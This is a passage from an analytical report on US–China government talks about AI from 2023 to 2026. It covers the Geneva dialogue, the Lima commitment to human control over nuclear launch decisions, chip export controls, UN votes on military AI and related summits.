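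The accounts also differ on why the Chinese delegation behaved as it did. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials sincerely found the subject remote, because they were thinking about using AI throughout the economy and not about systems that might surpass human abilities. His other explanation was that they tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Center says the Chinese side chose not to take the risks seriously because it had something to gain. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. He told the newspaper that Chinese developers follow American work closely and have fallen behind because they lack compute, not because they planned to.

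Officials who find the danger remote may change their minds when they see better evidence of it. Center thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and Singer reports that a Shanghai laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Better evidence would do much less to persuade officials who suspect a trap, because the more serious the danger looks, the more an American rival could gain by exaggerating it.

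Memory may also have exaggerated the contrast between American hopes and Chinese indifference. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang had seemed serious at Woodside about a channel for AI emergencies, comparable to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. That would explain why the Americans arrived in Geneva with high hopes. But neither government mentioned an emergency channel in its account of Woodside, and in May 2024 American officials were telling reporters to expect very little from Geneva. They may have been keeping public expectations low while privately hoping for more. By 2026, however, an emergency channel was on the agenda of a new summit, which may have influenced how people remembered the earlier talks.

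### Did Beijing send the wrong people?

Several commentators blame the failure on the delegations, though the official list of Chinese participants makes this explanation look too simple. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting "a mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Singer describes the delegations similarly.

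| Chinese body in Geneva | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Led the delegation, through its department for North America and Oceania |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds and directs research; led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces most of the country's AI rules |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the technology industry, including chips and telecommunications |
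| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, including the building of data centers |
| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Coordinates foreign policy for the Communist Party; Wang Yi is its director |

Only two of the six bodies deal mainly with foreign policy. The other four regulate AI, fund it or plan the infrastructure it runs on. Judged by the institutions represented, the Chinese delegation was at least as technical as the American one, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Commerce includes both BIS and the government's main technical standards body, which had just set up an institute to test AI models. The White House did not specify which part of the department the officials came from.

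The Chinese delegation was also broader than Washington had predicted. Shortly before the meeting, an American official expected people from only the Foreign Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, according to Eva Dou of the Washington Post. Beijing had either added four other bodies or told Washington about them late. If Beijing had wanted only to protest about chips, it would hardly have needed to send its internet regulator and science ministry, though it might have sent them to make the protest look like a discussion.

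However, a list of ministries is weak evidence about the people they sent. The six bodies sent roughly nine officials, or one or two each. A ministry with thousands of engineers can easily send someone from its international department who knows the official position but little about how to test a model. The delegation's leader also matters more than its other members, since junior Chinese officials rarely depart from what their leader has said. Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States and its neighbors, so he would naturally have treated AI as one dispute among many. The American participants spent seven hours with their counterparts, so their impression that few were technical experts deserves some weight.

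The American half of the claim has the same weakness. Chhabra and Center both held foreign policy and national security posts. Technical experts may well have supported them, as *MAD problem* also reports, but the White House named nobody else. The administration had ruled out technical collaboration before the meeting, which gave Beijing less reason to send its best specialists. Specialists from the two sides could have compared definitions and asked questions, but they could not have started any joint work.

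The mismatch was probably more about purpose than expertise. As Singer writes, the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI", and their public descriptions of the talks had differed since November 2023. A few more engineers on the Chinese side would have made the discussion of risk better informed, but Yang would still have had instructions to protest against American restrictions.

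### A mostly American record

Most of the inside accounts are American, and they are less independent of each other than they may seem. The Los Angeles Times did not identify its four attendees, some of whom may also have spoken to other reporters or to the commentators, who were not in the room. Only about nine Americans were present, so several matching accounts may come from the same two or three people.

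The Americans also have reasons to remember the meeting as they do. Officials whose talks achieved little will find it more comfortable to blame the other side than their own preparation. Their recollections also tend to match their current advice. Center and Remler, who want Washington to be wary of Beijing, stress Chinese maneuvering, while Sullivan, who wants the talks to continue, stresses the areas for further work. Their accounts may still be true, and the Chinese summary also includes their central point, that the Chinese delegation objected to the controls.

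Wider histories of the period also rely mainly on American accounts. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* and tried to check their accounts against press reports and official statements. They acknowledge that some of what they heard may be "self-aggrandizements" and hope that scholars will one day see China's internal records.

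For now, evidence of the Chinese side's thinking comes mainly from the Foreign Ministry's summary and from scholars who were not in Geneva. One of them, Li Haidong of China Foreign Affairs University, told the Global Times the day after the meeting that China wants stable relations with the United States so that AI can benefit everyone, and that its delegates had therefore pointed out what Washington was doing wrong. Li was defending his government in a state newspaper, so his account is not strong evidence of what the delegates were thinking. But it is consistent with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which treats fair access to technology as part of governing AI. Officials who held that view would have considered chips relevant to the talks when they brought them up.

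## How was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons reached, and what does it commit the two countries to?

After Biden and Xi met in Lima, each government put the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons in its own summary of the meeting, in wording that officials had almost certainly settled beforehand. Neither leader signed anything. The commitment is narrow, because AI could influence a decision to launch in many ways without making the decision itself. But according to Sullivan, it took more than a year to get Beijing to agree to it.

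### Matching texts, but no joint document

The Chinese Foreign Ministry published two accounts of the meeting on November 17. The first was its readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added a longer explanation, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table compares both with the White House readout.

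| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Cooperation | Improve international cooperation and "promote AI for good for all" | The same, with "enhance" for "improve" | The same, with "for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed" it | The leaders "affirmed" it |
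| Military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Develop it with a "prudent and responsible attitude" |

The American readout and the Chinese overview make the same points in the same order. Both first say that the countries had held a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI and had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. The paragraphs are so similar that the two press offices are unlikely to have written them separately. When a reporter in Lima told Sullivan that he had obviously negotiated the agreement ahead of time, he did not deny it, according to the White House transcript. He said the agreement would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", so he was not expecting a separate document. His 2026 article calls it a "joint statement", which fairly describes the wording, but the two governments did not issue a single text.

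The first Chinese readout is harder to interpret. It left out AI risk and military AI but kept the sentence on nuclear weapons, which suggests that Beijing treated that sentence as the main result. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the sentence came at the very end of the main text, and took this as a possible sign of reluctance. The ministry's overview makes the reluctance look less important, because it lists all the AI points among the meeting's "common understandings." The two governments had described the Woodside and Geneva meetings quite differently, but their fuller accounts of the Lima meeting contain the same commitment.

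### From the 2022 pledge to Lima

Two years earlier, at an August 2022 conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials could then ask China and Russia, the other two nuclear powers recognized by the treaty, to match it.

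Days before the Woodside meeting in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons such as drones. They made no such pledge. A year later, Sullivan said only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". Washington had probably asked for it, and Beijing had refused or put it off.

In the same month, the two governments resumed official talks on nuclear arms. The talks soon stalled, and a senior American official complained publicly about how little China was responding, according to a press report, *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. On July 17 the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it was suspending the arms control talks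 because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

Beijing had linked nuclear talks to Taiwan, not to chips. That makes the Lima statement more surprising, since Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons four months after his government had stopped discussing them. One explanation is that Beijing did not regard the sentence as arms control. Each government put it in its paragraph on AI, and it does not address how many warheads China may build, the subject Beijing least wanted to discuss. Calling it an AI matter allowed Beijing to agree without giving up its protest over Taiwan.

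Some practical cooperation on nuclear risk continued despite the suspension. Three days before Lima, a senior official told reporters on a press call (White House, 2024) that in 2024 each country had, for the first time, notified the other before launching an intercontinental missile. The official also said that preparations for the leaders' meeting had been under way since Sullivan visited Beijing in late August. Asked what Biden hoped to bring home, the official said there was no long list of deliverables and did not mention a nuclear statement. Either the wording was not yet certain or the White House wanted to announce the statement itself.

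In September 2024, between the Beijing visit and Lima, South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI. About 60 countries endorsed the summit's non-binding "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it, though it had endorsed a shorter text at the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023. Human control over nuclear weapons was only one of the blueprint's many principles, and Beijing may have objected to others or to a document that Washington's allies had organized. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since Seoul, he said he could not speak for China's decision-making.

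Sullivan gives his fullest explanation in the article carried by Mint. He writes that Chinese officials are "inherently skeptical" of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Agreeing to it with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. He therefore rejects the idea that the agreement was easy to reach.

A UN vote earlier in November 2024 gives some independent support to the point about Russia. A committee voted 165 to 2 for a resolution encouraging countries to address the dangers of military AI, with only Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China was not among the six countries that abstained. So Beijing had already been willing to differ from Moscow on military AI in general, though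 doing so alongside 160 other countries is less conspicuous than doing so in a meeting with the American president.

Sullivan is the only source for the claim that the negotiation took "more than a year." That period could include long stretches in which nothing happened, and he has an interest in making the result look hard-won, but the claim is consistent with the failure to agree at Woodside. If it is right, the discussion began well before the Geneva meeting, and Geneva was not the source of the statement. The statement more likely came out of Sullivan's meetings with Wang Yi, which American officials described as the place for difficult, low-profile conversations.

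### Xi's complaint at the same meeting

Xi criticized the chip controls in Lima before he endorsed the sentence on nuclear weapons. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), he spent considerable time on technological competition in his opening remarks, with reporters present, and told Biden that "'small yard, high fences' is not what a major country should pursue". According to the ministry's overview, he went further and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext for "malicious moves" to contain other countries. He also listed China's right to development as one of four "red lines" that the United States must not challenge, along with Taiwan, China's political system, and democracy and human rights.

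Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said afterwards that "nothing surprising" came up in either leader's remarks. Neither Chinese text makes the sentence on nuclear weapons conditional on a change in the controls, which BIS tightened again 16 days later. Xi did warn that a country which "always says one thing but does another" damages trust. The Lowy Institute read the remark partly as a message to Donald Trump, who had just won the US election, and partly as frustration with Biden.

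### What the sentence covers

The sentence commits the two countries to *maintain* human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which implies that they already have that control. Neither had to dismantle a system or change a procedure to comply. The commitment covers only decision-making, which is one part of what militaries call nuclear command, control and communications. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists the other functions as situational awareness, planning, managing the forces and carrying out orders.

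The sentence is broader in one respect than most news reports suggested, because it doesn't mention AI. A simple mechanical trigger that fired missiles whenever sensors detected an explosion would violate it as much as an advanced AI model would. The link to AI comes from the sentences around it.

A false alarm in the Soviet Union in September 1983 shows how much the sentence leaves out. Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, but his job was to inform the people who did.

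Suppose a country gives Petrov's job to an AI model, which combines satellite and radar data and wrongly reports an attack. A second program lists the possible responses and ranks an immediate launch first, since the country's own missiles may be destroyed in twenty minutes. The president has a few minutes to read the screen and orders the launch. The country has kept its Lima promise because a human made the decision, even though the president relied on a false report that nobody in Petrov's position was there to question.

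Even an accurate model could mislead a president in this way. Imagine one that detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, and suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. Over a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack:

chance that an alarm is real ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1 percent

When the event a system is meant to detect is extremely rare, most of its alarms will be false even if the system is rarely wrong. A president who had been told that the system was right 99.99 percent of the time, to use an invented figure, would probably assume that most alarms were real.

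RSIS gives several reasons why AI could make this worse than older warning systems did. There are very few real nuclear attacks or near-attacks to train a model on, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data, and the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Fast output leaves people less time to think, and operators under pressure may trust a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. These reasons do not show that AI in early warning must be dangerous, and a good model might well have recognized the sunlight on the clouds that fooled the Soviet satellites. China and the United States made no promise in Lima about which of these uses to allow.

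The 2022 pledge by the three Western powers is stricter on this point. Reporting an attack is clearly an action "critical to informing" the decision, so under that wording a human would have to stay involved in Petrov's job. The Biden administration repeated the longer wording in its own rules in October 2024, when it barred American agencies from using AI to remove humans from those actions. Three weeks later in Lima, it settled for the shorter wording. Presumably Beijing would not accept more, although Washington may never have asked for the longer version.

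The sentence also doesn't define "human control". It doesn't specify which human must decide, how much time or information that person needs, or whether a leader may delegate the decision to a commander in advance. It doesn't cover conventional weapons either, although an AI error in assessing a clash at sea could start a war that later became nuclear.

### No inspections and no legal force

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise. Each can count the other's missile silos by satellite, but whether a person or a program makes the launch decision depends on software and procedures that both countries keep secret. Sullivan makes this point more generally in his article, where he contrasts counting missiles with "counting algorithms". Even full access to the computers might not be enough, because a record of an officer approving the machine's recommendation doesn't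 show whether the officer considered it or approved it automatically.

The sentence has no legal force either. It is a political commitment between two leaders, and Biden had about two months left in office. When reporters asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would honor it, he replied, "No, obviously not." Either country could abandon it without breaking a treaty or telling the other, and would risk only embarrassment if someone found out.

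### A first step or a cheap promise?

In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover (2024) called the agreement a "big victory" for Biden. Sullivan was more modest in Lima, saying that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and that the two governments could now build on this one to reduce nuclear and AI risk. In 2026 he added that it showed the two leading AI powers could manage a danger together while they competed.

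Skeptics argue that the two countries gave up nothing by making the promise. Sullivan himself said nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. Washington had already made a stronger promise in 2022. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Communist Party keeps very tight control over its armed forces, so Beijing had little reason to want a machine that could launch on its own. MacCarthy and Schonander's point that neither country's choice depended on the other's is hard to dispute.

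Both views can be right. The statement did almost nothing to limit what the two militaries do, but it is worth more as evidence about diplomacy, since Beijing had declined to say something this easy for at least a year and then said it. The delay suggests that Beijing objected less to the content than to agreeing with Washington about nuclear weapons at all. If so, the agreement was a real change in Chinese behavior. The delay is still discouraging, because a promise that required either side to give something up would presumably take much longer than one that neither side had planned to break.

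No second step followed the statement, which weakens the case for seeing it as a first step. Sullivan had told reporters that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that the choice was up to China. It was equally up to the next administration in Washington.

### The votes of 2025

Other countries soon tried to build on the Lima statement. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted nonbinding resolution 80/23, which the Arms Control Association's Michael Klare called the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command systems (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In the preamble of the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the Assembly quoted the Lima statement and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It went well beyond the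 statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system, and by urging nuclear powers to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this.

| Vote | Subject | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2024 | Military AI in general | 165–2–6 | For | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
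| General Assembly, December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

No country with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution on nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command systems, according to RSIS, and China abstained for similar reasons. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

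These votes did not break the Lima promise, because a government can keep the launch decision in human hands and still want AI in its warning systems. The benefits the Western governments had in mind lie in parts of the system that Biden and Xi's promise does not cover. Oddly, Britain and France opposed a resolution that also took note of their own stricter pledge, which suggests that nuclear powers dislike having others write rules for them even when they agree with much of the content.

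The US position on military AI in general changed more than China's. The United States supported the general resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later. Klare reported that the American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Sullivan had worried about whether China would separate itself from Russia, but by the end of 2025 the United States had voted with Russia on both resolutions, and China had opposed neither.

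### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The idea of human control came up again in September 2026, when Trump and Xi met at the White House. Xi said AI should stay "under human control", while Trump resisted new limits on the technology, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). At the UN in October, India backed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). India had abstained on the resolution the year before.

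Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Taken at face value, this agreement goes further than Lima because it covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. But its form is much weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks ("SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence"). The Chinese version is also vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua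 reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That is a proposal by one leader, and it doesn't mention the military.

Bessent's wording is also loose. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for example by pressing a button when a computer prompts them, and Bessent did not explain what makes a military action "major". Nine days after the meeting, neither government had said how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay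 with humans.

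## Did the chip controls hold back the talks?

When Biden left office on January 20, 2025, eight months after the Geneva meeting, the two governments had not held a second official round of talks on AI. The chip controls may have been part of the reason, since the Chinese delegation had protested against them in the first round. But Beijing and Washington had agreed in principle to meet again, and there were other obstacles. Chinese officials doubted the American account of frontier AI risk, the delegations may have been badly matched, the two countries were quarreling over Taiwan, and a US election was coming.

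### The second round that Beijing announced

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024, during his first trip to China as national security adviser. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on several Woodside commitments, including AI safety and risk. Sullivan was a little more specific on August 29, telling reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round" (the American Presidency Project's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China* (2024)).

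So Beijing committed to a second round more clearly than Washington did, which is odd if Beijing was the reluctant party. But diplomats say "at an appropriate time" when they have no date, and the phrase lets either government wait indefinitely without refusing.

In the same sentence, the Chinese ministry announced a video call between theater commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region. The commanders held the call in September. It was easier to arrange than a round of AI talks, which needs an agenda and delegations from several ministries. The Geneva meeting had not produced an agenda for another round.

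AI may not have been a priority in Washington either. A Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what American diplomacy would focus on until January. He named the drug trade and military communication, then listed dangers to manage, such as the Taiwan Strait and China's support for Russia's defense industry. He didn't mention AI, though he had discussed it with Wang only the day before. His answer was improvised and may have left out some priorities. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told China Daily that the visit showed Washington wanted to keep relations steady for the rest of Biden's term. If so, it had little reason to begin a difficult new negotiation in its last months.

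### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Beijing vetoed talks because of the chip controls | Beijing refuses AI meetings while the controls last, or cancels them after new rules |
| The chip controls used up the agenda | Meetings go ahead, but the delegates argue about chips and agree on little |
| Chinese officials doubted frontier AI risk | Beijing cooperates on other AI subjects and avoids commitments on extreme risks |
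| The delegations were badly matched | Talks go better when the governments send different people |
| Taiwan and the wider relationship got in the way | Beijing suspends AI talks when it suspends other contacts |
| The US election got in the way | The governments finish short tasks and put off work that would outlast Biden |

### A veto, or a cost?

The record is strong evidence that the chip controls did not simply block the talks. BIS issued a new package of controls on October 17, 2023 (Boak, 2023, *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions*), and Xi agreed to AI talks at Woodside 29 days later. Observers had warned that the new rules could overshadow a meeting between the presidents, but they also described Beijing's response as measured (Shi, *New US curbs on chip exports to China set to escalate battle*). The Lima statement came after more than two years of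 controls.

China also had reason to expect more restrictions when it sent its delegation to Geneva. ICAS's *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2024), a newsletter from a Washington research institute, listed the measures American officials were preparing that May. The Commerce Department was drafting one rule to restrict sales of powerful closed AI models to China, and another to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The Treasury was working on limits to American investment in Chinese AI. ICAS thought the friendly tone in Geneva was deceptive and expected the talks to turn "testy" later in the year.

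At the August meeting, Wang told Sullivan to end American "suppression" of China in trade and technology, but the ministry's account does not make the second round of talks conditional on this. That is evidence against the report in *MAD problem* that the Chinese delegation in Geneva refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. If Beijing set that condition in May, it dropped it by August without getting anything in return, so the simpler explanation is that Beijing never set it.

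Beijing could still have quietly blocked the talks by agreeing to a second round and never settling on a date. The public record does not rule this out. But it would have been poor leverage, because Washington would not have known that it was being punished or what it had to change.

It is much easier to show that the controls took time away from AI, because the Chinese summary of the Geneva meeting records the protest and Americans who were there remember it. Nobody has published how long the protest took. If the complaint and the American reply took two of the seven hours, they used more than a quarter of the only official round. Sullivan and Wang also had what Sullivan called "extended discussions" of economics and national security in Beijing, without agreeing. But Sullivan had 14 hours of meetings there that week, including sessions with Xi and a senior general, and his channel with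 Wang existed partly for such disputes. The same argument did more damage in Geneva, where there was less time and the subject was supposed to be AI.

The thinking behind the chip controls also limited the talks. Before Geneva, Washington had ruled out technical collaboration for fear of helping Chinese developers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that this danger varies a great deal with the subject. Joint tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons might reveal secrets about those weapons. They thought research on shared safety protocols, or on ways to verify what an AI developer is doing, would be more suitable. They also cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear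 detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away how American weapons worked. The Geneva delegations could not look for an equivalent in AI because Washington had excluded all technical collaboration.

According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire maintains that even tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He worked on the controls in the Biden administration, so he has an interest in believing this. The meetings of 2023 and 2024 support him in that cooperation remained possible, but the controls probably made it harder.

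### Did Chinese officials simply not believe in the danger?

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were not as "AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning they were less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the United States is focused on reaching AGI and China on spreading AI through its economy.

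Such doubts fit what Beijing agreed to. It accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons, which everyone understands to be dangerous, and it supported UN texts about AI and development. The doubts do less to explain why the second round of talks did not happen. Officials who doubt a danger lose little by attending a meeting about it, and Beijing had announced that it would attend.

The chip controls may also have contributed to China's doubts about frontier AI risk. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who was in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of compute, and that some think they may never catch up. If the controls caused that shortage, they also gave the Chinese government less reason to worry about losing control of the most capable systems, because its companies could not build them.

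But that chain of causes was probably weak in 2024, and Remler was speaking in 2026. A Washington Post article carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Chinese companies had a year to stockpile billions of dollars' worth of chips almost as good as the restricted ones before BIS closed the gap in October 2023. Money was another constraint. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

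### Would different delegates have helped?

A mismatch between the delegations could explain why the Geneva meeting was disappointing, but not why there was no second meeting, since the obvious remedy was to meet again with better-matched delegates. Beijing also chose its own delegates, so its choice may have reflected how it saw the talks rather than being a separate cause of their failure.

The Lima statement probably came out of the Sullivan–Wang channel. If so, officials with political authority and no special technical knowledge succeeded where Geneva's mid-level delegations had produced nothing. This is only a rough test, but it suggests that authority mattered more than expertise, at least for a one-sentence political promise. Expertise would matter more in agreeing on shared methods for testing models.

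This complicates some of the advice commentators have drawn from Geneva. In 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander worried about rumors that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's highest body, to the new AI dialogue. They thought he would give the first meeting "a political tinge". But he might also have the authority to make an agreement. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom they quote, thought such authority would help only if both sides also brought real experts.

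### Taiwan and the wider relationship

Disputes over Taiwan had interrupted other talks, most recently in July 2024, when Beijing suspended the nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Six weeks later, Beijing announced the agreement on a second round of AI talks, in the same readout in which Wang told Washington to stop arming Taiwan. If the dispute had blocked the AI talks, Beijing should have suspended or avoided those as well.

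Beijing was selective on military matters too. During the August visit, Sullivan became the first American official in eight years to meet Zhang Youxia, one of China's most senior generals. He expected progress on military communication, although a Chinese television reporter reminded him that the Biden administration had announced 15 arms sales to Taiwan.

In August, Sullivan reported that work on the other Woodside commitments, on drugs and military communication, was continuing under the same chip controls. This is also evidence against general bad feeling as the cause. It suggests the cause was specific to AI, which could be the controls or the novelty of the subject.

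### The election and the calendar

The election could explain the lack of a second round under Biden even if the two governments had no dispute. They took 181 days to get from the Woodside agreement to the Geneva meeting. If they had taken as long after the August 28 agreement, the second round would have fallen on February 25, 2025, five weeks after Biden left office.

A second round should have been quicker to arrange than the first, since officials already knew their counterparts. But Beijing had less reason to hurry, because the U.S. election was ten weeks away and nobody knew whether the next president would want the dialogue. After Geneva, Manoj Harjani had warned in his RSIS commentary that a Trump administration might suspend it. Chinese officials would have been preparing experts for a process that might end in January. When a reporter asked whether Chinese officials seemed nervous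 about a change of president, Sullivan replied that they recognized elections and transitions as "sensitive periods". He refused to guess at their views beyond that.

The record of what the governments did and didn't finish also fits this explanation. The commanders' call and the Lima statement were short, self-contained tasks. Xi could endorse a sentence about nuclear weapons with a president who had two months left because it required no further work. Harjani had suggested in May that future AI talks take up human control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders dealt with it without another round.

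The chip controls probably contributed to the delay of more than three months between Geneva and the agreement to meet again, which the calendar doesn't explain. The delegates left Geneva with an argument about American restrictions and a general promise to carry out what the presidents had agreed, but without a list of joint tasks that officials could have started on in June. Limited time and low priority in both capitals are enough to explain why no second round took place, but the controls helped to make it a low priority in Beijing.

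### Cooperation on AI at the United Nations

The United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024. China backed the American-led text in March, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, and the United States backed the Chinese-led one about seven weeks after the Geneva talks. If Beijing had been refusing to work with Washington on AI because of chips, it should have refused at the UN as well.

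Each government backed a document that its rival would present as a diplomatic success, when it could have stayed neutral without losing anything, which is decent evidence against a boycott. But the resolutions were easy to support, because they apply to civilian AI and a country that opposed help for developing countries would have annoyed most of the Assembly. Their common theme, development, was also Beijing's preferred subject. The agreement shows that the two governments could cooperate on AI when the text required little of them and didn't focus on extreme risks.

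### Who attended the Seoul summit?

The AI Seoul Summit of May 21–22, 2024, the successor to Bletchley, is a better test because it was about AI safety and opened a week after Geneva. Accounts conflict on what part China played.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China took part in the summit in person, with representatives from government, companies and universities. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) also lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions. But the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that no Chinese government official attended, though Chinese representatives were invited to the ministerial session and signed a statement there. ICAS claims that the US State Department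 blocked China from the summit.

Much of the confusion probably arose because the summit had two parts, an online meeting of national leaders on May 21 and a meeting of ministers in Seoul on May 22. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministerial meeting. A writer thinking of the leaders' session could fairly report that China was absent. Britain co-hosted the summit and Japan attended the ministers' sessions, so their accounts of who was there deserve more weight than the other two. ICAS names no source for its claim about the State Department and misdates the Bletchley summit by a year.

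China did not sign the ministers' statement, contrary to the Canadian foundation's report. The British government lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, but not China. The signatories agreed to work out thresholds at which AI poses severe risks, including when a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons or can evade human oversight. Six months earlier, at Bletchley, China had signed a more general warning about such dangers. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did sign a separate set of company pledges in Seoul.

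China attended but did not sign. If it had been boycotting AI safety over chips, it would have stayed away. Its choice fits better with doubt about frontier AI risk, or with reluctance to endorse a text that American allies had organized. If ICAS is even partly right, though, the United States caused some of the distance between the two countries.

### Scientists and former officials

Scientists in the two countries had been in closer contact than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues counted papers on AI safety by researchers in the United States and checked where their foreign co-authors worked. China overtook Britain as the most common partner country in 2017 and stayed first in every later year they counted. Most of the American papers had no foreign co-author, so China had a large share of a fairly small group of papers.

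These figures cannot show how the chip controls affected collaboration. They leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. The last full year is 2022, and the controls began that October. Researchers also usually start working together months before they publish, so work on almost all the papers counted began before the controls. The figures do show that American and Chinese scientists were used to working together on AI safety when the controls began. Newer data are needed to tell whether they continued.

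Track 2 talks continued in 2024. Former officials, business leaders and scholars held the second meeting of a China–US AI dialogue by video on August 7, three weeks before Sullivan reached Beijing, according to *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), published by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA). CPIFA led the Chinese side, which included a former ambassador to Washington. The American co-chairs included Craig Mundie, a former senior Microsoft executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. CPIFA is close to the Chinese government and is unlikely to have hosted the meeting if Beijing had objected to discussing AI with Americans.

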